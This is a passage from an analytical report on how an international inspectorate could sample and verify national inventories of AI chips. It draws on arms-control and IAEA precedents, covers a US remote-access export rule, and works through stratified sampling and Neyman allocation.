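States also resent judgments about their trustworthiness. In the early 2010s, Russia objected that the IAEA's move toward inspections tailored more closely to each state's circumstances gave the agency's staff too much room for subjective and political judgments. The agency had to write long explanations for its members. An inspectorate for AI chips would face the same complaint if it based its sampling rates on a private opinion about which operators lie.

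### Access to military sites

Arms-control treaties have usually let inspectors into military sites while restricting what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, calls this "managed access". During a challenge inspection, which one party can request if it suspects another of a violation, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number or percentage of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

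That random choice of buildings is a form of sampling, and chip inspectors could adapt it directly. But the precedent is untested, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The timetable would also be too slow for chips. The host can take up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the perimeter. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, but a person could carry a Blackwell chip out in a backpack.

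The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provides better evidence, because inspectors used its procedures many times before visits stopped in 2020. Every missile had a unique identifier. At each base, inspectors received a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each, then chose one missile to check. The host covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design of its most sensitive weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. The procedure failed because relations broke down, and there is little sign that it exposed secrets.

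A chip check could follow the same pattern. Inspectors would post people at the exits and then choose identifiers from the list. Military technicians would remove the storage drives from the selected servers, bring the servers to a bare room, and let inspectors confirm the identifiers and run their tests. Inspectors would never see the programs or the rest of the hall. They would still have to guard against someone swapping a server on the way to the room, perhaps by sealing each one before it moved.

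Some agencies may object to the list, since the number and location of their chips could reveal what they are working on. The state could then submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each line, a short code that does not reveal the line but would no longer match if anyone altered it. When inspectors selected a line for the sample, the state would disclose only that line, and inspectors would check that it matched the fingerprint. This would protect the locations, but the state would still have to disclose the number of chips in each performance class, because inspectors need it to plan the sample.

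Nuclear safeguards allow a more generous exception. A non-nuclear-weapon state can withdraw nuclear material from routine safeguards while it uses the material for a military purpose that its treaty permits, such as fuel for a submarine. No state had used this provision when Australia and Brazil opened talks with the IAEA about it in the early 2020s. The exception became disputed once Australia sought to use it, and its plan has drawn repeated objections from China at the agency's meetings.

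Scher and colleagues would use different verification methods for military clusters, and a state might also ask for fewer checks there, which would make missing chips harder to detect. In the example, if the inspectorate divides its 300 checks in proportion to the number of chips, military sites receive 8. If the state removed 4,000 of its 6,000 military Blackwells, enough to reach the goal quantity, the chance of finding a false item would be 74 percent with eight checks, 49 percent with four, and zero if military sites were exempt.

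Inspectors would need 18 checks to raise the chance of detection to 95 percent. That is only 6 percent of their budget, because 4,000 chips are a large part of a small stratum. Reducing the number of military checks therefore saves very little work and makes a large violation much easier.

The political damage would probably be even greater. Rival states are likely to fear military AI most, so a low inspection rate for military chips would undermine their confidence in the whole agreement. Every other party would want the same concession, and each would have a reason to move chips into restricted rooms. The inspectorate can be flexible about notice, covers, escorts and the nationality of its inspectors, but it should be much less willing to give up checks.

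### Chips on the territory or chips owned by national companies

Before an inspectorate divides a country into regions, it has to decide which chips to count in the national inventory. It could count every chip on the country's territory, or every chip the country's companies own anywhere in the world.

For the United States, a count by territory and a count by company nationality could differ greatly. Epoch AI notes that US hyperscalers fairly often build data centers abroad. A territorial count assigns the chips in those data centers to the host country. A count by nationality assigns them to the United States but leaves out foreign-owned chips on US soil. Epoch AI's figures group chips by where the company is based, so they do not show how many chips are in each country.

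For China the two counts are probably closer. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, and most of their chips are likely to be in China. But neither count would include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, a Chinese developer might rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia from a Malaysian company. Those chips would be in Malaysia's inventory if Malaysia had joined the agreement.

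The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons applies safeguards more broadly, to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. This closes gaps, but under the same rule some chips would be counted twice. An American company's data center in Germany is on German territory and arguably under American control, so both states could honestly declare the same 50,000 chips, which would overstate the world total.

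The list from which inspectors draw their sample is better organized by the chips' location than by their owners' nationality. Inspectors need the host state's permission to enter a building, and that state can compel the operator to let them in. Recording nationality in a separate column is still useful. If each state also reports the chips its companies own abroad, the inspectorate can compare an American report of 50,000 chips in Germany with Germany's own declaration. Either government would then need the other's help to hide those chips.

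A territorial inventory depends on wide membership because it does not cover chips in countries outside the agreement. The parties would need a separate rule against renting computing power in those countries. Some host countries have begun to collect the data that a territorial declaration would require. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

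### What a region captures

Within one country, region is mainly a proxy for travel cost. If a check in a remote province costs four times as much as one near the capital, a standard rule for estimating a total with a fixed budget would halve the sampling rate there. That is reasonable for finding honest mistakes, but a government planning a diversion can also tell which provinces are remote, and would prefer one that inspectors rarely visit.

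Region also matters when the law differs within a country. Greenland and the Faroe Islands belong to the Kingdom of Denmark but have a different nuclear safeguards agreement from Denmark itself. An AI agreement could face similar cases in autonomous territories, free-trade zones and foreign military bases. If inspectors need a different permit in one of these areas, or can't compel an operator there to cooperate, they should treat the area as a separate region even if it contains few chips.

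The third use is to account for diversion risk. A chip near a busy port may be easier to smuggle out than one in the middle of the country. To see how much this matters, suppose the example's country has a capital region with 588,000 chips, an inland region with 294,000 and a border province with 98,000, each with the same mix of classes and operators. A proportional sample would put 30 of the 300 checks in the border province. If 4,000 Blackwells disappeared there, the chance of detection would be 71 percent, the same as for the country as a whole.

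Seventy-two checks in the border province would raise that chance to 95 percent. The other two regions would then have 228 checks instead of 270, and the chance of detecting an equal loss there would fall from 71 to 65 percent. Moving these checks is worthwhile only if smuggling from the other regions is harder. If the government itself is diverting chips, it can truck them from the capital to the port, and the extra checks at the border will have made that diversion less likely to be detected.

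The evidence that diversion risk is higher in some places also comes from comparisons between countries. Those comparisons are meaningful because countries have customs borders and different laws, but they are of little use for judging whether chips in one province are less safe than chips in another. Two or three regions, drawn around real differences in travel or law, are probably enough for a national inventory.

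### The zones of the 1990 treaty on forces in Europe

Arms controllers have counted equipment by region before. Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with separate limits for artillery and other weapons. To prevent a surprise attack, the negotiators also set limits for zones within that area. In the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries, each alliance could have 7,500 tanks in active units. On the northern and southern flanks, each could have 4,700.

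Each larger central zone included the smaller ones, so an army could move tanks outward from the center without breaking a limit, but it could not mass them in the center. Tanks were counted by both location and owner, so an American tank in West Germany counted toward the limit for the zone where it stood and toward NATO's total.

Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. This was legal, but it showed how much depends on where the outer boundary is drawn. The Soviet government also transferred several army divisions to the navy's coastal defenses and claimed that their equipment no longer counted, although only the name of its operator had changed. Other states rejected this, and the dispute delayed ratification until the Soviet Union gave way in 1991. A government that moved commercial chips into a military category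 to avoid inspection would be trying something very similar.

The zones also soon became outdated, because the negotiators had drawn the flanks along Soviet military districts and the Soviet Union dissolved a year later. Russia then complained that the flank limits kept it from placing forces where it wanted them, particularly in the North Caucasus during the war in Chechnya. The parties redrew the flank zone in 1996. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

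Its inspection rules required each state, after the main reductions, to accept a yearly number of regular visits equal to 15 percent of its declared units and installations. Escorts could refuse to open a container that measured less than two meters in any dimension, but they had to declare whether it held equipment subject to the limits. This exception makes sense for tanks but would not work for chips, because a crate of that size could hold hundreds of them.

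A tank in Portugal posed much less danger to Warsaw than one in East Germany, so a tank's zone partly determined the threat it posed. But a chip's location hardly changes what it can do, because a user can reach it over a network from anywhere. Limits on the number of chips in each region would therefore achieve little within one country, though between countries they may help a government keep chips within reach of its laws. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for instance, some authorized companies would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule.

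### The US rule of November 2026

The United States has since replaced it with a rule that combines performance, operator and region. Before that rule, Chinese companies could not easily buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had advised that its export controls did not cover selling computing capacity as a service.

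The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centers that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies with headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because it is an interim final rule, the bureau may still revise it and will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already supplying restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

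The performance threshold is 12 million TPP. TechCrunch equated this with about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, and dividing the threshold by the H100's score gives 758. About 300 B200s or 2,400 A100s would also reach it. The threshold is roughly one-thirteenth of the example's goal quantity but 47 times the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several sites, because the bureau adds up "linked data centers" that share work or resources.

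The operator test requires a license if the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a restricted country. Exporters must find out whether the data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from such a country. If the data center can't or won't answer, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The test also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule "looks through the direct customer".

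The bureau regulates the user, who is the hardest party to record in a chip inventory. It can do so because it requires exporters and data centers to check their customers and keep records. Even so, a chip can sit in the same rack for years and need a new authorization because a different customer has begun to use it. The rules also exempt computing power that companies use only to recommend products or content to people, and nobody could verify that by inspecting the hardware.

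The regional test applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports of advanced chips to these countries now require a license whether or not a restricted customer is involved. The government can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the bureau's summary names only the five.

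Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments, so identical chips bound for the same city can face different rules depending on who will receive them. This may be a sensible use of limited attention for a regulator worried about smuggling. An inspectorate would have more trouble defending the same distinction, because it would be sampling American operators less on the assumption that they are honest.

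The monthly reports could nonetheless be useful to inspectors. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That is most of what an inspectorate would need to sort chips by performance, operator and region. The reports don't include serial numbers, so inspectors couldn't use them to ask for a particular chip. But they could add up the chips that American companies had received in Malaysia and check Malaysia's declaration against a total that didn't come from the Malaysian government.

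## Combining the groupings into a workable number of strata

An inspectorate that sorts chips by class, operator and region at once quickly ends up with too many groups. Suppose it uses the three performance classes and reduces the operator types to three by merging research institutions with the smaller commercial operators. It also divides the capital region in two and the inland region in three, so with the border province there are six regions. This gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 cells, one for each combination of class, operator type and region. With all four operator types there would be 72.

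Each cell needs at least two checks because one observation is not enough to calculate a variance, as *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) notes. Two checks in each of the 54 cells would use 108 of the 300 checks. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) recommends a working minimum of about three precise measurements per stratum, which would use 162.

Inspectors can estimate the variance within a cell from two checks, but the estimate tells them very little. If one chip in a hundred is false, there is a 98 percent chance that both sampled chips are genuine, and the inspectors would then estimate the variance as zero.

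The minimums also take checks away from the cells that hold most of the computing power. The smallest cells, such as military Blackwells in the border province, have 600 chips each, so two checks there mean one for every 300 chips, about eleven times the average rate. In 26 of the 54 cells, the state could remove every chip without reaching the goal quantity of 10,000 H100e.

Suppose the inspectorate meets the minimums first and divides the other 192 checks among the strata in proportion to their number of chips. If the state took 4,000 Blackwells from hyperscalers in the capital region, the inspectorate would have about a 63 percent chance of detecting it, compared with 71 percent for a simple random sample.

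### A test for each variable

Four questions can help decide whether a variable should define strata:

1. Do its groups differ in computing power per chip, or in how often the declaration is wrong?
2. Does it change the cost or method of checking a chip?
3. Does the agreement need a separate result for each group?
4. Can inspectors confirm the label without relying on the state?

A variable is worth using if the answer to at least one of the first three questions is clearly yes and inspectors can at least partly confirm the label. Confirmation matters because a state that controls a label can move chips into whichever group inspectors check least. The table applies this test to the example.

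| Question | Performance class | Operator | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different computing power or error rate? | Yes: a Blackwell has eight times the power of an older chip | Little difference in power; error rates unknown | No difference in power; error rates unknown |
| Different cost or method? | Somewhat: chips declared as old need more physical examinations | Yes for military sites, which need special procedures | Somewhat: travel costs differ |
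| Separate result needed? | Probably, if the agreement limits computing power | Yes for military chips, which rival states fear most | Rarely |
| Label confirmable? | Mostly, but a strong chip can run slowly | Partly: inspectors can see who controls entry | Yes, on arrival |
| Best use | Strata | Military and civilian strata; separate reports for other types | Order of the list; separate reports |

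In the example, stratifying by the four operator types, with checks in proportion to the number of chips, reduces the standard error of the estimated total only from about 46,000 H100e to about 45,400. Stratifying by class eliminates the error if the labels are true, because all the chips in a class have the same computing power in this simplified inventory. Stratifying by region has no effect because every region has the same mix of chips. In a real country, a region with many new data centers would have more Blackwells, but the class strata would already account for most of that difference.

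Region could still pass the test where local law differs, as in an autonomous territory.

### Alternatives to a full cross-classification

The inspectorate can still use operator and region without creating a stratum for every combination. The simplest way is to merge combinations that contain few chips before drawing the sample. Merging guarantees a number of checks for the merged group, but not for each combination within it. If inspectors merge military chips from all six regions, they might check none of those in the border province.

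It matters which cells they merge, as a method from household surveys shows. The US Current Population Survey and National Crime Victimization Survey select only one primary sampling unit, such as a group of counties, from each stratum. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) describes this design as efficient in theory, but it has no unbiased estimator of variance, so some statisticians prefer to select two units. Those who select one usually pair similar strata and compare the results. If y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the values drawn from two strata with means μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and variances σ<sub>1</sub>² and σ<sub>2</sub>², then on average

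$$E[(y_1-y_2)^2] = \sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$$

When two strata are paired to estimate variance, the squared difference between their chips includes the gap between the strata's means as well as the two variances. Two genuine Blackwells from neighboring regions both have 2.5 H100e, so their squared difference is correctly zero. A Blackwell and an older chip differ by 2.2 H100e, which gives a squared difference of 4.84 when it should be zero, because the chips within each stratum are identical. An inspectorate should therefore merge across regions first, then across operator types, and keep the classes separate.

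Keith Rust and Graham Kalton found in 1987 that the variance estimate becomes more biased as statisticians combine more strata into each group, so *Bayesian Estimation of Variance under Fine Stratification via Mean-Variance Smoothing* (2026) favors pairs. *A Bayesian Approach for the Variance of Fine Stratification* (2021) recommends choosing the pairs before drawing the sample, for example by location or size. Otherwise, inspectors could pair strata whose results happened to agree and understate the error.

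Another option is to make region a reporting domain, a group that gets its own result but not its own sample size. Inspectors draw the sample without regard to region, then analyze the checks from each region separately. This takes no checks away from other places, but chance determines how many fall in each region. With 300 random checks, the border province would get about 30, and usually between 20 and 40. If all 30 chips were genuine, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 10 percent of the province's chips were false. That could still be more than 9,000 chips, so the regional result would be weak.

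Random variation is a bigger problem for small groups. Military sites would receive eight checks on average, but would have a 4 percent chance of receiving three or fewer. If other governments want assurance about military chips in particular, the inspectorate should fix the number of checks at military sites in advance.

Sorting the list by region gives each region a nearly fixed share of the checks without separate regional strata. Suppose 100 checks go to the 200,000 Blackwells. The inspectorate sorts them by region, picks a random starting point among the first 2,000 lines, and takes every 2,000th chip from there. The border province has 20,000 Blackwells, so it receives ten checks. Sorting by operator type within each region also spreads the sample across operators.

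This method, called systematic sampling, is easy to carry out, but most pairs of chips can never appear in the same sample. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, explain that an unbiased estimate of the variance requires every pair to have some chance of being selected together. The sample is also predictable, because an operator that knows one selected chip can find the others by counting 2,000 lines at a time in either direction. If the list contains eight-chip servers in slot order, every selected chip will be in the same slot, because 2,000 is a multiple of eight.

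The inspectorate can avoid the predictability by cutting the sorted list into 100 blocks of 2,000 chips and drawing one chip at random from each block. The border province still receives ten checks, but one selected chip no longer reveals the others. Each block acts as a stratum with one check, so the inspectorate can estimate the variance by pairing neighboring blocks. An operator that sees inspectors check a chip could otherwise infer that no other chip in its block will be checked that round, so the inspectorate should save a few checks for a second draw from the whole list.

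Balanced sampling is a more ambitious method that selects a random sample whose estimated totals match, or nearly match, totals the inspectorate already knows from the declaration. The inspectorate could match 13 totals, the number of chips in each of three classes, four operator types and six regions, instead of setting a sample size for each of 72 cells.

The standard technique, the cube method, starts with each chip's intended probability of selection. It then adjusts these probabilities at random, step by step, until each is either one (the chip is in the sample) or zero. Each step brings at least one probability to one or zero while keeping the totals balanced. Exact balance usually becomes impossible near the end, so the final steps balance the totals only approximately. The method preserves each chip's original chance of selection throughout.

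The method guarantees checks of a particular combination, such as Blackwell chips run by the military in the border province, only if the inspectorate adds a total for it. Statisticians can only approximate the variance of the resulting estimates. A state's experts would find the draw harder to follow than a lottery within a few named groups. Matching the sample to declared totals also doesn't protect against a false declaration.

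Tillé and Wilhelm compared how evenly several methods spread a sample of 50 points over a grid of 1,600, with lower scores for a more even spread. Simple random sampling scored 0.31, the cube method 0.21, and 25 strata with two points each 0.10. A version of the cube method that also avoids neighboring points scored 0.06, and systematic sampling scored 0.05. The comparison suggests that simple strata or a sorted list can provide most of the benefit, although a list of chips is not a square grid and an even spread does not guarantee accuracy.

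### How the IAEA forms strata

Nuclear inspectors already sort declared items into strata, mainly by type of item. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a stratum as a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics whose declared values rest on a common accounting method. These characteristics include enrichment, chemical composition and container size. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, add that items in a stratum should contain similar amounts of nuclear material and be measurable in similar ways. Inspectors try to separate large items from small ones and uniform material from mixed material, then make a sampling plan for each stratum.

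Their example is a uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders. The figures are invented but meant to be realistic. The plant's three strata are 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. A diverter seeking one significant quantity would need material from at least four depleted cylinders, but from only two in either of the other strata.

Even a large nuclear plant may need only a few strata. The IAEA's manual divides about 68,000 items at a fuel fabrication plant into seven strata, with average contents ranging from 0.4 to 20 kilograms of uranium per item. Chip classes separate large items from small ones in the same way.

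IAEA inspectors verify the inventory of one "material balance area" at a time, usually a facility or part of one. They already know its operator and location, so they do not need strata for operator or region. The chip inspectorate has 300 checks for an entire country, so it needs another way to divide them among operators and regions.

A diverter can take a little uranium from many containers, so the IAEA plans for gross, partial and very small defects, often with a different measuring method for each. Chip inspectors mostly just need to check whether the right chip is there, because nobody can remove a tenth of a chip and leave the rest working normally. They therefore have less reason to form strata around the precision of their instruments.

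But chip classes are less stable than nuclear categories. Enriched uranium remains useful for decades, while a leading chip soon becomes an ordinary one.

Chips and uranium cylinders can both be moved between inspections. The IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at once, or within a short period, to prevent operators from "borrowing" material from one facility so that inspectors count it again at another. A chip is easier to carry than a uranium cylinder, although a borrowed chip would need a copy of the missing chip's identifier. Chip inspectors should therefore visit several regions at the same time, whether or not they use regional strata.

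### A layout for the example inventory

The best layout for the example has six strata: the three performance classes, each divided into civilian and military chips.

| Stratum | Chips | Declared H100e | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Blackwell-class | 194,000 | 485,000 | 3 |
| Civilian H100-class | 370,000 | 370,000 | 3 |
| Civilian older | 390,000 | 117,000 | 3 |
| Military Blackwell-class | 6,000 | 15,000 | 3 |
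| Military H100-class | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Military older | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| All | 980,000 | 1,000,000 | 18 |

The minimums use only 18 checks and leave 282 to divide according to the purpose of the inspection. Even if the inspectorate divided them in proportion to the number of chips, it would have about a 71 percent chance of detecting the loss of 4,000 civilian Blackwells. The 54 cells reduced that chance to 63 percent.

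Putting the military Blackwells in their own stratum makes military checks much more efficient. If 4,000 of the 6,000 were missing, three random checks in that stratum would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Sampling from all military chips together would take 18 checks to reach the same chance.

The older military chips need a stratum too, although their declared computing power is well below the goal quantity. Disguising about 4,550 Blackwells as older chips would hide 10,000 H100e.

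Within each stratum, the inspectorate should sort chips by region, operator type and site, cut the list into equal blocks and draw one chip at random from each block. It can then report results for regions and types of civilian operator as domains, with a warning about how few checks each result is based on.

The main alternative is a layout with only the three class strata, where each list begins with the military chips. If 100 checks go to Blackwells, the 6,000 military ones fill exactly three blocks and still receive three checks. The inspectorate would get the same protection without a separate military stratum.

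Using three strata is safer if the state can easily change which rooms count as military. With six strata, if the state reclassified 50,000 civilian Blackwells as military and inspectors still sampled only three chips from the military stratum, the chance of detecting the loss of 4,000 from that stratum would fall from 96 to 20 percent. To prevent this, inspectors would have to recalculate the sample sizes after every new declaration. With three strata, moving chips between military and civilian rooms would not change how often inspectors checked them.

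However, with three strata, inspectors may miss a small military group entirely when its class receives few checks. If only 20 checks went to older chips, each block would contain 20,000 chips, and inspectors would have an even chance of checking none of the 10,000 older military chips. Six strata are the better choice if the parties can agree on a list of restricted rooms and want every class of military chip checked. If they cannot agree on what counts as military, they should use three.

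## Dividing the sample to estimate total computing power

Inspectors who suspect that the declared total of 1,000,000 H100e is wrong can estimate the error by recording a gap for each chip they check, equal to the H100e the state declared minus the H100e they find. A genuine chip has a gap of zero, and an empty slot that should hold a Blackwell has a gap of 2.5. Inspectors then scale up the sampled gaps to estimate the gap for the whole inventory, and subtract that from the declared total to estimate the country's real computing power.

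The precision of the result depends partly on how the inspectorate divides its 300 checks. The calculations here use only the three performance classes. Separating the military chips would change the figures little, because those chips account for less than 3 percent of the declared computing power.

### Why inspectors should measure the gap

Suppose that 0.5 percent of the Blackwell-class chips, 1 percent of the H100-class chips and 4 percent of the older chips are missing. These rates are invented, but operators probably lose track of old equipment more often than new. At these rates, 1,000, 3,800 and 16,000 chips are missing, respectively, which makes the true gap 11,100 H100e.

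With 300 random checks and no strata, the standard error of the estimated gap between declared and actual computing power is about 6,090 H100e. When inspectors ignore the declared values and estimate the total only from what they find, the standard error is about 46,000 H100e. Measuring gaps removes most of that error because the declaration already accounts for the difference in computing power between a Blackwell and an older chip.

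Sorting the chips by class removes the same error as correcting a prediction does, so an inspectorate that has done one gains little from the other. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found this for image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. Once they had stratified the sample, correcting a prediction estimated accuracy about as well as averaging the sampled results directly.

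*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) addresses a similar problem in grading essays. A language model scores every essay, and people score a sample and use the differences between the two sets of scores to correct the model's average. Stratifying helps if the average difference varies between strata, whether or not the essays in a stratum have similar scores.

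In the chip example, the average gap per chip is 0.0125 H100e for Blackwells, 0.010 for the H100 class and 0.012 for older chips. These averages are so close that dividing the checks among the classes in proportion to their chip counts gives a standard error of about 6,100, no better than without strata. To do better, the inspectorate has to check some classes at a higher rate than others.

### Neyman allocation

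Let N<sub>h</sub> be the number of declared chips in class h, n<sub>h</sub> the number that inspectors check, and S<sub>h</sub> the standard deviation of the gap within the class. Inspectors multiply the average gap in each class's sample by N<sub>h</sub> and add the results. The variance of this estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$V=\sum_h \frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}$$

The exact formula for sampling without replacement subtracts a small correction, but it makes no practical difference with 300 checks among 980,000 chips.

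More checks in a class reduce its term, but the checks must add up to n, which is 300 here. To find the best division, write A for the sum of N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> over all classes. Then

$$V=\frac{A^2}{n}+\sum_h n_h\left(\frac{N_hS_h}{n_h}-\frac{A}{n}\right)^2$$

Multiplying out the square confirms that the two expressions for V are equal. The first term is the same however the inspectorate divides its checks. The second is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>/n<sub>h</sub> equals A/n in every class. The variance is therefore smallest when

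$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_hS_h}{\sum_i N_iS_i}$$

Neyman allocation gives more checks to classes that are larger or whose gaps vary more, and the standard error falls to A/√n.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) proved the rule with much the same algebra. He described its use in a survey of Poland's working class, and argued that it would be unreasonable to sample districts where 60 percent of people were workers at the same rate as districts where 5 percent were.

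Others had found it before him. According to Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, Gram published the result in 1883, and Tschuprow and Kowalsky published it in the 1920s. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe an acrimonious dispute over who deserves credit for the basic results of sampling theory. William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* is the standard textbook treatment.

### Unequal costs and small strata

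Checks may cost more in one class than in another. If a check in class h costs c<sub>h</sub> and the inspectorate has a budget C, it should spend its money so that the last dollar reduces the variance equally in every class. One more check in class h reduces the variance by about N<sub>h</sub>²S<sub>h</sub>²/n<sub>h</sub>², so one more dollar reduces it by that amount divided by c<sub>h</sub>. Making this quantity equal across the classes gives

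$$n_h = C\,\frac{N_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_i N_iS_i\sqrt{c_i}}$$

This is the rule that would halve the sampling rate in a remote province where checks cost four times as much.

Chips declared as old need more physical examinations, so suppose that checking one costs twice as much as checking any other chip. A budget for 300 ordinary checks then pays for 99 Blackwells, 107 H100-class chips and 47 older ones, and the standard error is about 6,140. If the inspectorate ignored the cost difference and kept the proportions that are best for equal costs, the same money would give a standard error of about 6,220, so it doesn't need precise costs.

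It may not know the total cost in advance either. Kadane had this problem when planning an audit of a government database. He could guess how much harder one kind of record would be to check than another, but his estimate of the overall cost could have been wrong by a factor of two or even five. He therefore put the checks in order. After one check in each stratum, the next always goes to the stratum where it reduces the variance most per dollar, so the allocation is optimal whenever the money runs out.

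Chip inspectors could use such a list when they do not know how long a visit will last. But the method works only if the decision to stop does not depend on the results. A host that ended a visit as soon as inspectors found an empty slot would bias the estimate.

The formula can also assign a stratum more checks than it has items. Mergerson (1988), in *Allocations Requiring 100% Sampling in Some Strata*, gives an example from the US Department of Agriculture with three strata of 100 items each. To reach the required precision, the formula gave sample sizes of 13, 19 and 127. The statistician then examines all 100 items in the third stratum and recalculates the other two sample sizes, which become 16 and 24. If a recalculated sample size is larger than its stratum, the statistician repeats the procedure.

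Mergerson's total falls from 159 to 140 because he set a target for precision and the third stratum no longer contributes any error. An inspectorate with a fixed number of checks would instead give the 27 surplus checks to the other strata. Tillé and Wilhelm say that the problem of allocating more checks to a stratum than it has units almost always arises in surveys of businesses, where a few firms are enormous. It can't arise with 300 checks and classes of at least 200,000 chips, but it could if inspectors sampled whole data centers.

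### The best division for the example

To use the formula, the inspectorate needs S<sub>h</sub>. Let x<sub>h</sub> be the declared power of a chip in class h, and assume that a false item has lost all of it. If a share p<sub>h</sub> of the items is false, the gap is x<sub>h</sub> with probability p<sub>h</sub> and zero otherwise. The average gap is p<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub> and the average squared gap is p<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>², so the variance is p<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>² − p<sub>h</sub>²x<sub>h</sub>², and

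$$S_h = x_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

If every class has the same error rate, the square root cancels out of the formula. The number of checks in each class is then proportional to N<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>, the computing power declared in that class. This compute-weighted allocation gives 150 checks to Blackwells, 114 to the H100 class and 36 to older chips.

With error rates of 0.5, 1 and 4 percent, N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> is about 35,300, 37,800 and 23,500, so the best allocation shifts checks toward the older chips. The table compares four ways of dividing the 300 checks when the true gap is 11,100 H100e.

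| Allocation | Blackwell-class | H100-class | Older | Standard error (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 110 | 117 | 73 | 5,580 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5,680 |
| Compute-weighted | 150 | 114 | 36 | 6,020 |
| Proportional to number of chips | 61 | 116 | 123 | 6,100 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error by 7 percent compared with compute-weighted allocation, and by 9 percent compared with allocation by number of chips. The inspectorate could get the same improvement with about 50 to 60 more checks. Equal allocation does well only because the three values of N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub> happen to be similar.

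Even the best allocation gives only a rough estimate of the gap. The 95 percent range is about 10,900 H100e either way, so an inspectorate whose estimate was exactly right would still report a range from nearly zero to 22,000. Cutting the standard error to a tenth of the gap would take about 7,600 checks. Even without those extra checks, the estimate of the country's total computing power is accurate to about 1 percent, which may be good enough for an agreement that caps the total.

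The estimate is rough because the sample contains fewer than five false chips on average. Each false Blackwell that inspectors find represents about 1,800 others, so it raises the estimated gap by 4,500 H100e. Inspectors also have a 58 percent chance of finding no false Blackwells. They would then estimate S<sub>h</sub> as zero for the class with half of the country's computing power, and understate the error of their result.

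### When the inputs are wrong

Small mistakes in the allocation do little harm. If n<sub>h</sub>\* is the best number of checks for class h, dividing the second term of V by the first gives the proportional increase in variance:

$$\sum_h \frac{(n_h-n_h^*)^2}{n\,n_h}$$

Moving ten checks from Blackwells to older chips raises the standard error by less than half a percent. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that compromises between Neyman and proportional allocation have a similar flat region. In the example, the halfway point is 86, 116 and 98 checks, with a standard error of about 5,690.

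Larger mistakes matter more, especially when a class gets too few checks, because n<sub>h</sub> is in the denominator. In the example, compute-weighted allocation has 16 percent more variance than Neyman allocation, mostly because older chips receive 36 checks instead of 73.

Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none. Suppose the inspectorate gets the error rates backward and expects 4 percent in the newest class and 0.5 percent in the oldest. It will then make 204, 79 and 17 checks, and its standard error will be about 7,530, above the 6,100 it would get by dividing the checks in proportion to the number of chips.

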